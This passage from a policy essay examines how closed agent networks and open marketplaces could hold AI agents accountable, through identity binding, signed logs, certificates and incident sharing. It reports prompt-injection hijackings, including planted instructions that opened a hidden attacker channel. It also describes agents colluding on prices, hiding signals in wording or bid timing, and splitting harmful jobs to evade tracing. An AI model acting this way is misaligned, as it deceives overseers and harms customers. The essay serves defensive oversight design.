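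A closed circle and a marketplace that admits anyone who accepts its terms both belong in the middle row. A firm can be in an open environment without knowing it. If a wholesaler builds a chat service for human customers and the dental practice sends its agent there, the wholesaler's agent is dealing with software the wholesaler knows nothing about.

### Treating strangers as hostile

The Gradient Institute advises operators in open environments to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, because a swindler can easily cooperate at first. It cites an experiment in which one persuasive adversary joined a debate among AI agents and lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

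An operator can follow this advice and still serve strangers if it limits what its agent can do. The wholesaler's agent might answer questions from a catalogue and turn orders into standard forms, but not change prices or issue refunds. Before launch, testers would pose as hostile customers. They would also take the place of the agent's language model and try to get around the agent's limits. These limits leave people less to oversee, but they also prevent the agent from negotiating.

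An operator that wants a more capable agent can join voluntary shared infrastructure, such as identity issuers, reputation systems and tool registries. The institute calls this polycentric governance, meaning that several independent authorities operate in the same domain. Most of this infrastructure is still immature. Technical standards for credentials exist, but agents have no widely trusted issuer comparable to Let's Encrypt, so operators who join should still limit how much their agents risk with each counterparty.

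### What agreed rules make possible

Suppose the dental practice's agent orders 200 boxes of gloves and the wholesaler sends 2,000. Each firm has a log of what its own agent did. But the logs may use different names for the agents and the order, and either firm could have edited its own. The Gradient Institute describes how a group with agreed rules could join such logs:

1. Every agent has an identifier that leads to a verified person or organisation.
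2. Each firm signs the records of its own agents' actions.
3. A shared log stores the records in a way that reveals any later change.

Signing a record commits a firm to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that version is true. Investigators can then compare it with the other party's version and look for the first message where the two differ.

Even when two agents hold identical records, they can interpret them differently. In one of the institute's examples, a buyer and a supplier exchange an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent as 18 crates on 3 July. A group can prevent this by agreeing on units and date formats.

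Credentials are also easier to withdraw inside a group, because the issuer knows who might check them. In an open network, an issuer has no reliable way to tell every possible counterparty that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for a long time. If a 24-hour credential is stolen and the operator discovers the theft at a random point in those 24 hours, the credential will keep working for another 12 hours on average.

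Withdrawing permission helps only if agents check whether they still have it. The institute describes a buyer that cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to spend more than the new limit allows. The group could require agents to confirm their permission just before closing a deal, or give buyers a cooling-off period to cancel.

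Members of a closed circle can agree to rules that make them report incidents they would rather keep quiet. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain failures that were already public, because firms worry about their reputations. If a web page hijacked one wholesaler's agent, a mandatory report would let other members block the page before their agents read it.

Members of a closed circle can also test their agents together. A firm can't look inside its partners' agents, so on its own it can only test against imitations. A circle can require members to put their real agents in a shared test environment. Testers could then plant a hijacked agent and see how far its malicious instructions spread.

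A group can get each of these benefits while admitting strangers who accept its rules. Someone needs the power to suspend members who break the rules, but a group can have that power whether it is easy or hard to join.

### Making people answerable for agents

Chan and colleagues propose ways to make someone answerable for an agent even when its counterparties belong to no common group. One is identity binding, in which an issuer verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or to particular actions. They compare this to a car's number plate. The link is useful even when others share responsibility, such as a manager who reviewed the agent's work or the company that employs its user.

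Chan and colleagues also propose certificates, which might state which tools an agent can use, how capable it is, how much it may do without human approval and how it handles confidential information. If counterparties preferred agents certified for safe behaviour, developers would have a reason to build more of them. But it may be impossible to establish that an agent will never break a safety rule, so the proposed certificates would include only claims that someone can feasibly check.

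Each running copy of an agent could have its own ID, which would hold its certificates and link it to any agents it created. Investigators could then trace a harmful job that one agent had split into innocent-looking tasks for several others.

All of this depends on the certifiers. TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from looking approved. A closed circle with a careless certifier could have the same problem, and its members might check one another less because they trusted the certificates. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

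### What outsiders can no longer see

Because ERC-8004's records are public, Xiong and colleagues could estimate how many of its reviewers were fake. A closed circle could have just as many fake reviewers without any outsider finding out. Agoragentic chose to publish an account of the fraud on its marketplace, but a company with more to lose might not.

Some frauds are visible only across several circles. Suppose a swindler steals one $190 advance in each of 20 circles. Each circle receives a single complaint, which could stem from an honest mistake. Only someone with records from all the circles would see 20 thefts totalling $3,800.

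Circles can share warning signs without sharing members or customer records. The Gradient Institute points to a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by using SWIFT to share patterns rather than customers' data. But the banks had a common organisation to run the trial, and rival agent networks may not have one.

Members of a circle may also share a flaw. Suppose three agents check each invoice, and each misses one false invoice in 20. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one false invoice in 8,000. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, all three will miss one in 20.

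Agents in open markets share weaknesses too, because many firms use the same few models. A closed circle makes this worse if it requires every member to use one approved platform. But unlike an open market, a circle can require members to disclose which models they use, so that it can look for shared weaknesses.

A single issuer of credentials is another shared weakness, as the DigiNotar break-in showed. If an attacker broke into a circle's only issuer, every member that accepted its credentials without further checks would be exposed at once.

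A circle's managers also can't be sure that its agents communicate only with other members. The security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and receive messages from an attacker's bot. If this happened to a member's agent, a log of the circle's own channels would not include the conversation.

Agents that a circle refuses may go somewhere with fewer rules. In one such place, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. The network had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents.

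We don't know whether any of these agents joined Moltbook because others had refused to deal with them. Correspondent banking provides better evidence that refusals can make activity harder to see. After large banks stopped serving small banks, some payments took longer and less transparent routes.

### Can regular partners keep prices high?

The long relationships that keep partners honest with one another can also help sellers overcharge their customers. Suppose *n* equal sellers in a circle all charge a high price and split the profit. If one undercuts the rest, it takes the whole profit for one round, but then the others cut their prices too and nobody earns anything. Let *δ* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. With the total profit per round set at 1, staying at the high price is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) to each seller, and undercutting is worth 1. The high price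 therefore lasts if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

*δ* has to be at least 67 per cent with 3 sellers and at least 95 per cent with 20. Sellers can therefore keep prices high more easily in a small circle of regular partners. If outsiders could enter freely, a newcomer with no stake in the high price could undercut everyone.

Sellers' agents don't need to exchange messages to collude. Each can learn from past prices that competitors match its price cuts and follow its increases. The Gradient Institute also warns that agents might hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids. A firm whose agent colludes usually profits from it and has little reason to investigate, while its customers pay more.

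The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. A station might also adopt the software for reasons that affect its profits, such as a change in local competition, so the researchers used adoption decisions at company headquarters to isolate the software's own effect.

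Profit margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. If margins had risen only because the software reduced costs or predicted demand better, stations without local competitors should have gained too. The software therefore seems to have weakened competition, even though it could not send messages to other stations.

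In the 2020 version of their study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets rose by 28 per cent when both stations adopted the software. The Gradient Institute, citing the published study, puts the increase at roughly 36 per cent for markets with two or three stations.

Those stations sold to any driver and did not choose their competitors, so they were not a closed circle. The study shows that pricing software can raise margins without messages between sellers, but it does not show that closing a market makes this more likely. The software also predates agents built on language models.

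A closed circle could make overpricing easier to detect, because whoever runs it can see every seller's prices and look for matching increases. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, which would give it a reason to ignore the problem. A competition authority with access to the same data would not have that conflict of interest.

### What public bodies are asking for

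Public bodies have started with agents' identities and records. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs, how to link their actions to a person's approval, and how to issue and revoke their keys. Their paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Two industry coalitions urged that investigators be able to check who an agent was acting for, what it was allowed to do and the context of each transaction (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

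NIST also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative that month. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the initiative aims to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent identity. In August, NIST warned in a blog post based on the public comments that many security problems with agents had troubled identity systems for decades. Booth (2026) followed in October with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

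Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and narrow permissions, Enterprise Security Tech reports. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital IDs for agents and said government agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

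Much of this work, including NIST's first project, concerns agents inside organisations. Better internal records would help investigators after an incident, but they wouldn't give a regulator the right to read a closed circle's logs or provide an issuer for independent agents. The Gradient Institute suggests that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise an issuer, but finds that no such body has taken on the job.

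### The privacy cost of tying agents to people

Suppose an employee uses an agent to find a lawyer and ask about reporting fraud at work. If the agent gave the employee's name to every website it visited, those sites could record it, and the employer might find out. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowing and the expression of new ideas, and could expose people to doxxing, the malicious publication of personal details.

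An ID that doesn't include a name can still be dangerous if someone logs its activity. An attacker could learn from a leaked log which agents handle large sums and which websites they use, then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

Keeping names with a trusted intermediary until someone needs them would reduce these risks, but Chan and colleagues leave open who could ask for a name and on what grounds. The intermediary would also be an attractive target for attackers. If the names were split equally among ten intermediaries, each as likely to be breached as a single large one, the average number of names exposed would be the same, but one breach could expose at most a tenth of them.

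Counterparties can guard against Sybil attacks without learning anyone's name if an issuer limits each person to one basic credential. The Gradient Institute notes that similar checks on people often rely on official documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which makes them hard to extend to everyone.

Some dealings do justify asking for a name. A supplier that gives the dental practice 30 days to pay has good reason to make sure it can find the practice if the money doesn't arrive.

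### What makes a circle open to inspection

A circle can be selective about its members and still let outsiders examine how it works. Several features would help, whatever its admission rule.

| Feature | What it allows an outside overseer to do |
|---|---|
| A verified person or organisation behind every agent | Find out whom to question or sue |
| Signed logs that an independent body can read | Reconstruct a disputed deal |
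| Incident reports that go outside the circle | Warn others about the same attack |
| Disclosure of the models and issuers members rely on | Look for shared weaknesses |
| Joint tests that outsiders can observe | Check claims about safety |
| Records of refusals and suspensions, with reasons | See whether the circle excludes honest newcomers |

The public logs of web certificates have some of these features, since they accept only certain certificates but anyone can read them. The Diamond Dealers Club was also selective, but it kept most of its rulings confidential, so an outsider would have struggled to find out how often members cheated or whether the rulings were fair.

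Open admission doesn't guarantee useful oversight either. Anyone can read ERC-8004's records, but many of them don't lead to a verified transaction or an identifiable person.

Fully public logs would be a mistake for most dealings between agents, because they would reveal what people buy and competing sellers could use them to match prices. A better option would be to give an independent body confidential access to the details and publish only totals, such as the number of incidents and refusals. That body would need access to several circles to detect a swindler who steals once from each.
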